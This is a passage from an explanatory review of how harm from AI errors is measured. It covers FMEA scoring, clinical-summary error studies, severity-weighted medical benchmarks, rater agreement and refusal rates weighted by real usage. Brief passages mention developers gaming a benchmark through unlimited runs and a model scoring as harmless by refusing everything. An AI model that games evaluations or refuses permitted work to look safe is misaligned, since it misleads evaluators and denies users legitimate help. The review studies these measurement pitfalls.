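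Mercolli and colleagues clarify the role of detection with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a bad outcome and works back to the events that could produce it. A faulty model output leads to a wrong prescription only if the doctors also overlook the fault, so the probability of a fault is multiplied by the probability that doctors overlook it. If the model misses a tumor on 3% of scans and doctors overlook a fifth of those misses, the error affects the treatment decision for 0.6% of scans. The hospital can therefore reduce the risk by improving the review, without changing the model. If better review lowered the detection score from 10 to 2, the risk priority number would drop from 240 to 48. Mercolli and colleagues advise against relying on a single barrier and suggest that hospitals also test the model regularly on their own set of difficult and corrupted scans.

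A detection score depends on the workplace as well as the model, and teams can easily overrate a safeguard. Reliamag describes a team that gives visual inspection a detection score of 2 because it catches "most" defects, when field data would support a 4 or 5. If the team made that mistake and also lowered severity by one point, a failure mode scored 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 would fall to 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 with no change to the product.

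### Errors in AI-written clinical notes

Few researchers who test AI summaries of medical records examine the harm that errors could cause. The scoping review *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* found that six studies, or 20% of its sample, analyzed failures, and only one examined risks to patients.

A Geneva group has since built an FMEA for this purpose, described in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026). Eight experts from several disciplines listed failure modes, drawing on earlier research and brainstorming. The final version has 14 failure modes, grouped into categories, and five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. To test it, the group had the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B write 36 discharge summaries from the real records of four patients at the Geneva University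 Hospitals. Reviewers then independently marked the failures in each summary, in two rounds.

Agreement between reviewers improved from the first round to the second, reaching a moderate to substantial level on which failure modes were present and a good level on severity and detectability. The reviewers gave the method an average usability score of 79.2 out of 100 and reported high confidence in their ratings. These results suggest that trained clinicians can use the scales consistently. They are weaker evidence about other cases, because the 36 summaries covered only four patients and all came from one model. The study measured agreement, usability and whether the content seemed complete and relevant, so it cannot show whether summaries with worse scores lead to more patient injuries.

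Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, collected far more data but used a simpler risk grading. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts. Most of the experiments tested a different prompt or workflow for GPT-4. For each note, two doctors from a pool of 50 compared every sentence with the transcript to find hallucinations, meaning statements the transcript did not support. They also checked every sentence of the transcript for relevant facts missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

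| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 (in notes) | 49,590 (in transcripts) |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That holds for a single error, since 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But there were 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so omissions would do more harm in total unless the average major hallucination was at least 3.4 times as harmful as the average major omission. The overall hallucination and omission rates don't show this difference in number because the first is a share of note sentences and the second is a share of sentences in the much longer transcripts.

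For the major errors, the team combined likelihood and consequence in a risk matrix adapted from medical-device standards. The consequence classes run from a passing injury or inconvenience for one patient to death or permanent disability for several. Likelihood runs from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%), and "medium" covers everything from 10% to 60%, so two errors rated "medium" can differ sixfold in frequency. Likelihood here is the chance that an error appears in the text, and consequence is the harm it could do if uncorrected. The matrix has no score for whether the doctor who signs the note would catch the error.

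A sample of 25 notes is too small to distinguish a "very low" likelihood from the bottom of "medium". One of the best prompts produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but if 11% of all notes written with that prompt contained one, a sample of 25 would still have none about 5% of the time.

The pooled error rates also average over very different setups. One series of prompt changes reduced major omissions from 61 to none, and major hallucinations ranged from 1 to 25 across experiments, each with 25 notes. The comparison with human doctors is also uneven. Earlier research found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note, counting errors of every severity, but Asgari and colleagues compared these figures with only their major errors. With minor omissions included, one of their two best prompts left out 3.4 facts per note, so its advantage over doctors is modest. In their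 own comparison, doctors' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts.

Other studies report much higher rates. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a safety check for medical summaries, cites one in which 42% of summaries contained at least one hallucination. Much of the apparent gap arises because that figure counts summaries, while Asgari's 1.47% counts sentences. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences had been in a different note, 42% of Asgari's 450 notes would also have contained one. The true share is lower, because some notes had several, but it is much closer to 42% than to 1.47%. Multiplying an error rate by the number of notes a hospital produces requires a rate per note.

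### Scoring benchmarks and company hazards

The quality of the benchmark limits any estimate that starts from an error rate. In their BenchRisk project, McGregor, Lu and colleagues apply failure analysis to benchmarks themselves (*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, 2025). A failure mode here is a way a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether to use a model. They collected 57 failure modes and 196 possible remedies from the documentation of 26 benchmarks.

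Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, the worst case, but no detection score. A benchmark earns points for the remedies it has in place. For example, developers can game a benchmark if they can run it as often as they like. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts such runs, which lowers the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns no points here. McGregor and colleagues add up the points in five areas and convert them to a scale from 0 (no known risk reduced) to 100 (all of it removed).

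Average scores ranged from 13 to 74. Most benchmarks scored lowest on longevity, meaning how long their results stay informative once developers can train on the questions. Only two scored above 28 on longevity, and both keep test material private. In another area, 16 of the 26 benchmarks had no remedy for a task defined too broadly to cover properly.

The scores depend on judgment. When five of the researchers separately assessed one benchmark, BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies. Their overall agreement was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. AILuminate, which scored highest, also shares an author with BenchRisk. But its lead is large, with an average of 74 against 61 for the next benchmark, and keeping its test material private plausibly explains part of that lead.

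Some companies score the hazards of their models in a similar way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks and quote one that scores each hazard from 1 to 64. The company is the chipmaker NVIDIA. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give its formula:

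risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other four items scores 0.5, 1 or 2. NVIDIA calls the first bracket severity, but it measures how long a hazard lasts and how suddenly it begins, not how much damage it does. A fault that instantly and permanently erased one user's saved settings would score 4 for severity, while one that gradually made thousands of people ill for a week could score 1. NVIDIA's staff consider the stakes at an earlier stage, when they grade the whole model from 1 to 5 by its intended use, capabilities and autonomy.

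NVIDIA's template gives disinformation an example score of 49, which the listed values can't produce because the two highest possible scores are 64 and 48. The figure may be a placeholder, and Simkin and colleagues say that the exact number for a single risk offers little insight. They want to use the scores to compare risks across models and help engineers choose between remedies.

### Why the product does not measure harm

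Suppose a chatbot has three failure modes that reviewers are equally likely to catch. The losses and frequencies behind the scores are hypothetical:

| Failure mode | Scores (S × O × D) | Risk priority number | QALYs lost each time | Frequency | Expected loss per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and grave | 9 × 2 × 3 | 54 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Common and slight | 3 × 6 × 3 | 54 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
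| More common and slight | 3 × 7 × 3 | 63 | 0.01 | 1 in 50 | 0.0002 |

The first two failures have the same risk priority number, but the first does ten times as much harm as the second. The third ranks highest, at 63, but does only a fifth as much harm as the first. Other scales would change the result. On Reliamag's occurrence scale, a 2 means 1 in 150,000 and a 6 means 1 in 80. With the same losses per error, the rare failure would then cause an expected loss of about 0.00007 QALY per use and the common one 0.000125. The common one would do almost twice as much harm, though both would still score 54.

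The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without showing how far apart they are. A severity of 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad, yet multiplying the scores treats it that way. On the same occurrence scale, going from 10 to 9 cuts the frequency by a third and the product by 10%, while going from 4 to 3 cuts the frequency by 87% and the product by only 25%. The distortion is greater for detection on the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, where a 10 means that more than 20% of failures go unnoticed and a 1 means fewer than 0.01%. Improving from 10 to 1 divides the product by ten but the number of unnoticed failures by at least 2,000.

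Adding the scores would track expected harm if each extra point on any scale multiplied the underlying quantity by the same factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying quantities. If that factor were ten, a rare, grave failure with a total of 14 would have a hundred times the expected harm of a common, slight one with a total of 12. Real scales have uneven steps, so neither the sum nor the product of the scores gives expected harm. Multiplying also produces many ties, since the 1,000 possible combinations of three scores have only 120 different products.

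The same fault appears in newer AI benchmarks that do not use the name FMEA. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, score answers to dangerous scientific questions with the formula

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is how hazardous the question is, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E is how usable the answer is as a set of instructions, and N is how much it adds to public knowledge, each from 1 to 4. An answer to a level-4 question with E + N = 4 scores 2, and so does an answer to a level-2 question with E + N = 8. If each hazard level stood for ten times as much damage as the one below, they would do equal expected harm only if the second answer was 100 times as likely to lead to damage, but its E + N is only twice as large. An answer to a level-5 question also scores only five times as much as an equally useful answer to a level-1 question.

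### Priority tables and the case for FMEA

Car manufacturers stopped ranking failures by the product of their severity, occurrence and detection scores in 2019, when the American and German industry associations published a joint FMEA handbook. Reliamag illustrates the reason with three failures that all score 100. One is catastrophic but rare (10 × 2 × 5), one is minor but impossible to detect (2 × 5 × 10), and one is moderate in every respect (4 × 5 × 5). Ranking by the product gives a team no reason to deal with the catastrophic failure first.

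The handbook replaces multiplication with a table that assigns each of the 1,000 combinations a high, medium or low priority for action. Severity has the most weight, so a failure that threatens safety normally gets high priority unless it is very rare and almost certain to be caught. The table also avoids distinctions that the scores cannot support. In Reliamag's example of an industrial pump, one fault scores 112 and another 98, so a cut-off of 100 would require action on only the first. The table gives both medium priority.

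Priority tables are better than risk priority numbers for deciding what to repair, but they are even further from measuring harm. An evaluator cannot add up two high and five medium priorities and compare the total with another model's. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that decisions about advanced AI need estimates in units of likelihood and harm. Risk priority numbers and priority classes have no units, so they cannot provide such estimates.

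Defenders of FMEA mostly accept this but say the method has another purpose. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) uses risk priority numbers to compare three ways of checking proton therapy, a radiation treatment for cancer. Experts scored 44 failure modes, first without checks and then with each method. Checks based on the machine's log files reduced the total risk score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7%, and an independent dose calculation by 8.5%. Emert and colleagues call their approach "semi-quantitative, not probabilistic" and warn against reading the percentages as estimates of clinical risk. They use them to see which parts of the treatment process each method covers, and recommend combining the methods.

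This defense works best when the differences are large and the decision is about where to put effort. The dose calculation's 8.5% is so far below the other two that a different scale would probably leave it last. The gap between 40.3% and 34.7% is much smaller, and unequal steps in the scores could reverse their order. Even a repair list can start with the wrong item, as happened with the failure mode that scored 63. A team can reduce that risk by reviewing every high-severity failure separately, whatever its product.

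Where engineers have data, they can replace the scores with measured quantities. In aerospace, a version called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) uses recorded failure rates for parts. Bednarczyk and colleagues use the same name for their method, but their scales are ordinal. A hospital could move closer to the aerospace version by counting errors per note and checking a sample of signed notes to see how many errors the doctors missed. The hospital would then have frequencies for occurrence and detection, but would still need experts to judge how much harm each missed error could do.

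## Benchmarks in which experts rate the severity of errors

Someone doing a failure mode and effects analysis still has to judge how much harm an uncaught error could do. In several medical benchmarks, doctors rate how badly each mistake in a model's advice could hurt a patient, and their ratings count toward the model's score. These ratings supply the severity factor that an error rate leaves out, but most of them only rank errors and don't measure the amount of harm. Doctors also tend to agree less about severity than about whether an answer is right.

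### How NOHARM rates medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026) is the most detailed of these benchmarks. It tests models on the questions that primary care doctors send to specialists. The researchers started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a doctor describes a patient in writing and a specialist replies from the records alone. They selected ten cases from each of ten specialties and changed details such as ages and lab values to hide the patients' identities. Specialists had to approve every case and its recommended answer. They also chose ten variants of each case that changed the description but not the right advice, for example by adding an earlier illness. The benchmark has 100 original cases and 1,000 variants.

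Because models answer in free text, the researchers needed a list of actions an answer might recommend. They asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions on each case and received 17,278. After they merged duplicates, 4,249 possible actions remained, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. Three doctors rated each action independently, for a total of 12,747 ratings. The list may lack an important action that none of the eight models suggested, and a tested model that failed to recommend it would lose no points.

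Experts rate each action from 1 to 9, and the rating combines whether a doctor should take the action with how much harm the wrong choice could do. Errors include failing to advise something the patient needs (omission) and advising something harmful (commission).

| Possible harm | Rating of an action the model wrongly omits | Rating of an action the model wrongly advises |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 7 | 3 |
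| Moderate | 8 | 2 |
| Severe | 9 | 1 |

Ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the benefit is uncertain, and they carry no level of harm.

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. Otherwise its severity drops by one level. This rule prevents one unusually worried doctor from inflating the results, but it leaves out many borderline errors. If each doctor independently had an 80% chance of calling an omission severe, all three would do so only 51% of the time, and at least two would 90% of the time.

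To score an answer, one language model lists the actions the answer recommends and matches them to the rated list, and a second model checks the matches. On 1,410 sample judgments, this automatic grader agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. The benchmark then calculates severity-weighted precision, which is the share of the tested model's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and severity-weighted recall, which is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. Both count a mild item once, a moderate item 8 times and a severe item 24 times. The benchmark also calculates an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low.

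A hypothetical case of urinary infection illustrates the effect of the weights. The experts rate an antibiotic 9, a urine test 8, a warning about when to come back 7 and an opioid painkiller 2. Model C recommends all of these except the antibiotic, and model D recommends all except the warning, so both wrongly recommend the opioid.

| | Model C (omits the antibiotic) | Model D (omits the warning) |
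|---|---|---|
| F1 without weights | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted precision | 9/17 = 0.53 | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| Weighted recall | 9/33 = 0.27 | 32/33 = 0.97 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

### Severe errors and the harm of doing nothing

The main analysis in *First, do NOHARM* covers 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, which search medical articles or guidelines before answering. If a doctor followed their advice exactly, it could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, as mentioned earlier. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no clear differences among them. All the systems gave worse advice on some variants of a case, though the right advice was the same. A benchmark with a single wording of each case would miss some of these failures.

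Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, which makes follow-through hard to estimate. A doctor may order an obvious blood test even if the model doesn't mention it, and then the omission does no harm. But an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one, so a doctor who trusts the model may not notice what is missing. The automatic grader counts many actions as omitted when the answer only implied them. This raises the reported rates, while the rule about unanimous ratings lowers them.

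The 37% figure for doing nothing comes from scoring a plan with no recommendations, whose only possible errors are omissions. The 37% therefore consists of cases with at least one action that all three doctors considered critical, and no model can make a severe omission in more cases than that. If omissions account for about four-fifths of the worst model's severe cases, that model left out something critical in roughly half of the cases where it could have.

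Compared with doing nothing, even the worst model reduces the number of cases with potential for severe harm by a third, which shows that advice can be valuable when there is no other help. But doing nothing is a weak comparator for most real consultations, because a doctor who writes to a specialist already has some plan for the patient. A better comparator is the plan the doctor would have followed without the model, which NOHARM also measured in a trial with physicians.

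### What the weights of 1, 8 and 24 mean

NOHARM weights a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one, but that ratio does not come from a finding about how much harm each does. NOHARM ranks the models under many sets of weights and uses Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changes between neighboring sets. Tau is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a tau of 1. The weights 1, 8 and 24 were the lowest that reached 0.95. There are 276 pairs among 24 systems, so a tau of 0.95 means about seven pairs would switch order.

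This is a reasonable way to choose weights for a leaderboard, because a small change in them will barely affect which model comes first. But the weights can misstate the amount of harm even when the ranking is stable. If a mild error takes away one day of a patient's good health and a severe error takes away a year, the severity weight would be 365. In the earlier comparison, model B did 56% as much harm as model A with a weight of 24. With a weight of 365, it would do 19% as much. B ranks first with either weight, but a hospital deciding how much more to pay for B would reach very different answers.

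The F1 score would not measure harm even with correct weights, because it depends on how much treatment each case requires. Suppose one patient needs four critical treatments and another needs one critical treatment and one minor one. A model that misses one critical treatment for each patient has a weighted recall of 75% for the first and 4% for the second, although the harm to each could be the same.

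The share of cases with potential for severe harm is more useful than the F1 score for estimating expected harm, because it is a frequency and does not depend on the weights. An analyst would still need estimates of exposure, follow-through and the size of a severe harm, for example in QALYs. *First, do NOHARM* warns that its harm rates describe a selected set of cases and are not rates of real clinical events.

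### Studies in which severity changes the comparison

Accuracy scores can hide differences in how severe the errors are. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* (Gulen, Gözden et al., 2026) compared intensive-care doctors with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 50 patients at a Turkish hospital. Both interpreted a blood test that shows whether the blood is too acidic or too alkaline, and whether the cause is the patient's breathing or metabolism. Critically ill patients often have two such problems at once, known as a mixed disorder. A separate panel of experts set the correct diagnoses.

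The doctors were right in 41 cases (82%) and ChatGPT in 36 (72%), a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers weighted each mistake by its harm. They gave the highest weight to calling a mixed disorder normal, because that could delay urgent treatment, a lower weight to mistaking a mixed disorder for a single one, and the lowest to confusing disorders of the same class. ChatGPT's mean harm score was 0.184, compared with 0.064 for the doctors. The 95% confidence interval for this difference was 0.032 to 0.220, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

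ChatGPT's score was 2.9 times as high as the doctors'. It made 1.6 times as many errors, and its average error had 1.8 times the weight. The detailed results show why:

| Type of error | Doctors | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed disorder called normal | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed disorder mistaken for a single one | 1 | 5 |
| Single disorder or normal result called mixed | 7 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 14 |

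The doctors mostly erred by suspecting too much, and ChatGPT by suspecting too little. The table also shows that ChatGPT's worse score does not depend on the exact weights Gulen and colleagues chose. ChatGPT made four more errors of each of the two types that miss a mixed disorder, and four fewer of the type that wrongly suspects one. The doctors could score worse only if a wrongly suspected mixed disorder had more weight than both types of missed disorder combined, which few clinicians would accept. The size of the gap is much less certain, because it depends on the weights and on a handful of patients at one hospital.

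Reporting severity as a share of errors can also be misleading. Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, had models answer questions about preparing for a bowel examination, with language models also playing the patients. Medically trained raters checked 50 conversations per model against a hospital's written instructions. They called an error harmful if following it could plausibly leave the bowel badly prepared, break a rule about medication or fasting, or force the hospital to cancel the procedure.

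| Model | Errors | Harmful errors | Replies with any error | Replies with a harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 11 (65%) | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 30 (52%) | 21.9% | 12.7% |
| Mistral Large | 114 | 37 (32%) | 31.9% | 13.1% |

Expected harm depends on how many replies were harmful, which the last column of the table shows. OpenAI's o3 made the fewest errors, though the largest share of them were harmful. Mistral Large had the smallest harmful share but made so many errors that it was still the most dangerous to rely on. It gave about five times as many faulty replies as o3 but only three times as many harmful ones, so the error rates exaggerate o3's advantage. GPT-4.1 gave one fewer harmful reply than o3 (9 against 10) despite making more errors, but that difference is too small to show that it is safer.

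A safety filter can reduce errors without reducing harm much. Kaumenova and colleagues used another AI model to find wrong replies and replace them with advice to contact the clinic. The filter removed 22 of Mistral Large's 33 harmful replies but only one of o3's ten. The label "harmful" covers outcomes ranging from a postponed appointment to a mistake with diabetes medicine, so the 11 harmful errors by o3 and the 11 by GPT-4.1 could do very different amounts of harm.

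An AI system can also give dangerous advice before reaching a correct final answer. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 patient cases step by step and asked AI systems what to do at each point, showing them only what doctors could have known by then. In cases from a Chinese heart department, 55% of the runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92% of its runs on these cases, but 35% of those runs included such a decision. The most common failure was not taking urgent action, and omissions also dominated in NOHARM.

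These figures are per run, and each run contains several decisions. Between 23% and 29% of individual decisions had potential for moderate or severe harm, depending on the stage of the hospital stay. Multiplying the 55% by the number of decisions a hospital makes would overestimate the number of such decisions about twofold.

### How far experts agree on severity

If another group of doctors would have rated the same errors differently, a harm score partly reflects the choice of raters. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

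κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) asked three radiology doctors to rate the severity of 572 wrong answers to multiple-choice questions as low, moderate or high. Pairs of raters gave the same label 46% of the time on average, compared with the 34% expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Here it was (0.46 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.18. Because agreement was so low, Farajiamiri and colleagues treat their severity results as exploratory.

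Raters agreed more in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026). Four clinicians rated 1,080 answers that health workers in Lagos, Nigeria, had written to patients' questions, half of them with help from ChatGPT. The clinicians rated safety on a five-point scale, and kappa was 0.50 for answers written with ChatGPT and 0.44 for the others. They agreed less on safety than on any of the other five qualities they rated. Kappa was about 0.6 for accuracy and above 0.7 for overall preference.

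Chen and colleagues report the lowest agreement, a kappa of 0.16, from a pilot study in which ten annotators with clinical backgrounds judged whether each of 50 mistaken decisions could cause moderate or severe harm. If each annotator saw such harm in a quarter of the decisions, a kappa of 0.16 would mean that when one annotator saw it in a decision, another would agree 37% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

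*First, do NOHARM* reports much higher agreement than these figures, at 95.5%, but this shows only that the experts agreed on what to do, not on how bad it would be to do otherwise. The researchers counted three ratings as concordant if they fell within a range of three points. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although they correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm. Three doctors who agreed only that a patient should have a certain drug, and then picked 7, 8 or 9 at random, would be concordant every time.

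A stricter figure from the same study suggests some agreement on severity. The three ratings were identical or only one point apart in 84% of cases, whereas doctors choosing at random between 7, 8 and 9 would agree this closely 56% of the time. This comparison is only approximate, because chance agreement would be higher if most ratings were 8s.

Kappas from different studies are also hard to compare, because kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose two doctors review 100 errors and agree on 90 of them. If each calls half of the errors severe, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each calls only ten severe, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.44, although they still agree on 90 errors. Kaumenova and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa for their ratings of correctness, because most replies were correct and kappa can be misleading in that situation.

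The choice of items has a similar effect. The radiologists rated only wrong answers, and the ten annotators rated only decisions already flagged as mistakes, so both groups had to make fine distinctions among bad options. The doctors in NOHARM also rated clearly good actions, which are easier to tell from clearly bad ones. Even so, in the studies in which experts rated harm specifically, one expert's rating of how severe a medical error is poorly predicts another's.

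The effect of disagreement between raters depends on how the ratings are used. If two doctors each called 100 of 400 errors severe but chose mostly different ones, their estimates of total harm would be the same, but a developer deciding which errors to fix first would get conflicting advice. Disagreement about how serious an error must be to count as severe is worse for an estimate of harm, because it changes the total. Chen and colleagues found a large gap of this kind between doctors and an AI judge. The judge rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the doctors' reference ratings. Using the judge's figure in the expected-harm formula would more than double the result.

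Many benchmarks rely on AI judges because doctors cannot rate every answer. A practical compromise is to have the judge rate every answer and doctors rate a random sample, then use the sample to correct the judge's overall rate. Chen and colleagues did this with three annotators per decision, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. The correction removes the judge's bias relative to that panel, but determining whether the panel is too strict or too lenient would require data on what happens to patients.

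### One score or several

In an early study, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) had clinicians rate answers to 140 medical questions from the public, judging harm separately from other qualities. The clinicians rated the possible extent of harm and its likelihood on separate scales, which correspond roughly to severity and follow-through. They considered 29.7% of answers from Google's Flan-PaLM model potentially harmful, compared with 5.9% of those from Med-PaLM, a version adapted to medicine, and 5.7% of those from clinicians. The gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians is less than one answer in 140. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the study could not measure how much the ratings depended on the rater.

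Combining harm with other qualities in one score makes models easy to rank, but the other qualities can outweigh the harm. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores harm separately. It contains 400 requests for advice from fictional people whose circumstances restrict what they can do, such as refugees without papers and workers who cannot leave their employer. The requests do not state these restrictions, so the model has to infer them. In one case, models told a child in debt bondage at a brick kiln to talk openly with his father and practice mindfulness.

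An AI judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for understanding of the situation, whether the person could follow the advice, tone, and honesty about uncertainty. These four scores make up the overall result. The judge scores safety from physical and social harm separately, with higher numbers meaning safer advice. Social harm includes punishment by the person's family, employer or community.

| Model | Overall | Safety from physical harm | Safety from social harm | Average safety |
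|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.39 | 3.48 | 2.68 | 3.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.99 | 2.99 | 2.73 | 2.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.60 | 3.05 | 3.07 | 3.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.44 | 3.12 | 2.78 | 2.95 |

GPT-6.1-Sol has a far better overall score than Kimi K2.6, but their average safety scores are equal. Averaging the overall and safety scores would put GPT-6.1-Sol ahead by 3.74 to 3.33, and readers might conclude that it gave safer advice. The safety average also hides that GPT-6.1-Sol is better at avoiding physical harm and Kimi K2.6 is better at avoiding social harm. The safer choice therefore depends on which kind of harm a user faces.

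The judge's scores agreed well with those of people from the regions concerned (kappa of 0.81 on a sample). When scoring harm, the judge is also given the restrictions that the request left out, which should make its task easier than judging harm from a patient's records. But the scores are still ranks, and they do not measure how likely someone is to follow the advice.

*SHARP* takes another approach and reports how a model performs on its worst answers. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, tested 11 models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive topics. Three AI judges scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, each from 0 to 1. The method combines the four scores, h₁ to h₄, into one number:

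L = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

An answer with two scores of 0.5 and two of 0 has an L of 1.39, and one with a single score of 0.9 has an L of 2.30. The logarithm makes L rise steeply as any score approaches 1, so very bad answers stand out. The main result for each model is the average of L over its worst 5% of prompts, which is about 45 prompts. Financial analysts use the same measure for investment losses and call it conditional value at risk.

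A model's average risk can obscure a few severe errors, which is why it helps to look at the worst answers separately. Suppose one model scores 1 on each of 100 prompts, and another scores 0 on 95 prompts and 20 on the other five. Both average 1, but over the worst 5% of prompts the first averages 1 and the second 20. Abhishek and colleagues report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst 5%, but their main results table does not show such a case. Ranking the 11 models by average risk or by their worst 5% gives the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Those two have almost equal averages (0.463 and 0.449) and similar worst-case results (3.50 and 3.78).

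A separate measure of the worst cases helps when the scale compresses the difference between bad and catastrophic answers, as most rating scales do, or when a decision-maker wants extra protection against disasters. An estimate of expected harm would not need one if the scores measured real amounts of harm, because a catastrophic answer would then have a huge value and raise the average. Like an error rate, a measure of the worst cases does not account for exposure. Abhishek and colleagues recommend their numbers for comparing models and do not claim that the numbers estimate real harm.

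A model can also get a low harm score on SHARP by refusing to answer, because the judges rate only what the answer contains. If it refused every request, it would look almost harmless on SHARP but would get the do-nothing result on NOHARM, which is worse than the result of any model tested.

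## Estimates of everyday harm from benchmark scores and usage data

Expert ratings supply the severity factor, but an estimate of harm in ordinary use also needs exposure and follow-through. Alongside their survey of benchmarks, Yu and colleagues made three estimates by combining benchmark scores with real-world data, covering risky content, copyright and adolescent mental health.

### Refusal rates weighted by prevalence

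The first estimate multiplies the share of risky requests that a model fails to refuse by prevalence, the share of real queries that fall into the same category:

frequency per query = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark of 5,694 risky prompts in 314 categories taken from government regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from *WildChat* (2024), a log of a million conversations with ChatGPT, whose creators gave people free access in return for permission to record their chats. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the inputs in the appendix give these results:

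| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused replies per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The table in the paper's main text mistakenly swaps the refusal rates and resulting frequencies for violent and sexual content, but not the prevalences. It lists a frequency of 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content. Multiplying the table's own inputs reverses the order, giving about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content. With the correct refusal rates from the appendix, sexual content is nearly ten times as frequent as violence.

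The adjustment preserves the ranking of models within one category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same prevalence. It can change the ranking by total, although Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking. Claude 3 Opus refuses 85% of the prompts on average across the four categories, and Meta's small Llama 3 8B refuses 83%. When the categories are weighted by prevalence, Opus would give about 20,000 unrefused replies per million queries and Llama about 13,700. This is because Opus refuses only 69% of the sexual requests, compared with Llama's 80%, and those requests dominate the total. On a school's platform that blocked sexual requests before they reached the model, Opus would give fewer unrefused replies than Llama, about 1,500 compared with 1,900.

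These frequencies don't account for severity. Many of the sexual requests may come from adults writing fiction, in which case answering them harms nobody. Replies about self-harm would cause more total harm than replies to sexual requests only if the average unrefused reply were more than 1,000 times as harmful. That is plausible if even a few such replies contribute to a death. Yu and colleagues add that harm need not grow in proportion to frequency. Doubling the number of failures on extremist prompts could far more than double the damage, because some material spreads from person to person.

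### Weaknesses in the refusal rates and the usage log

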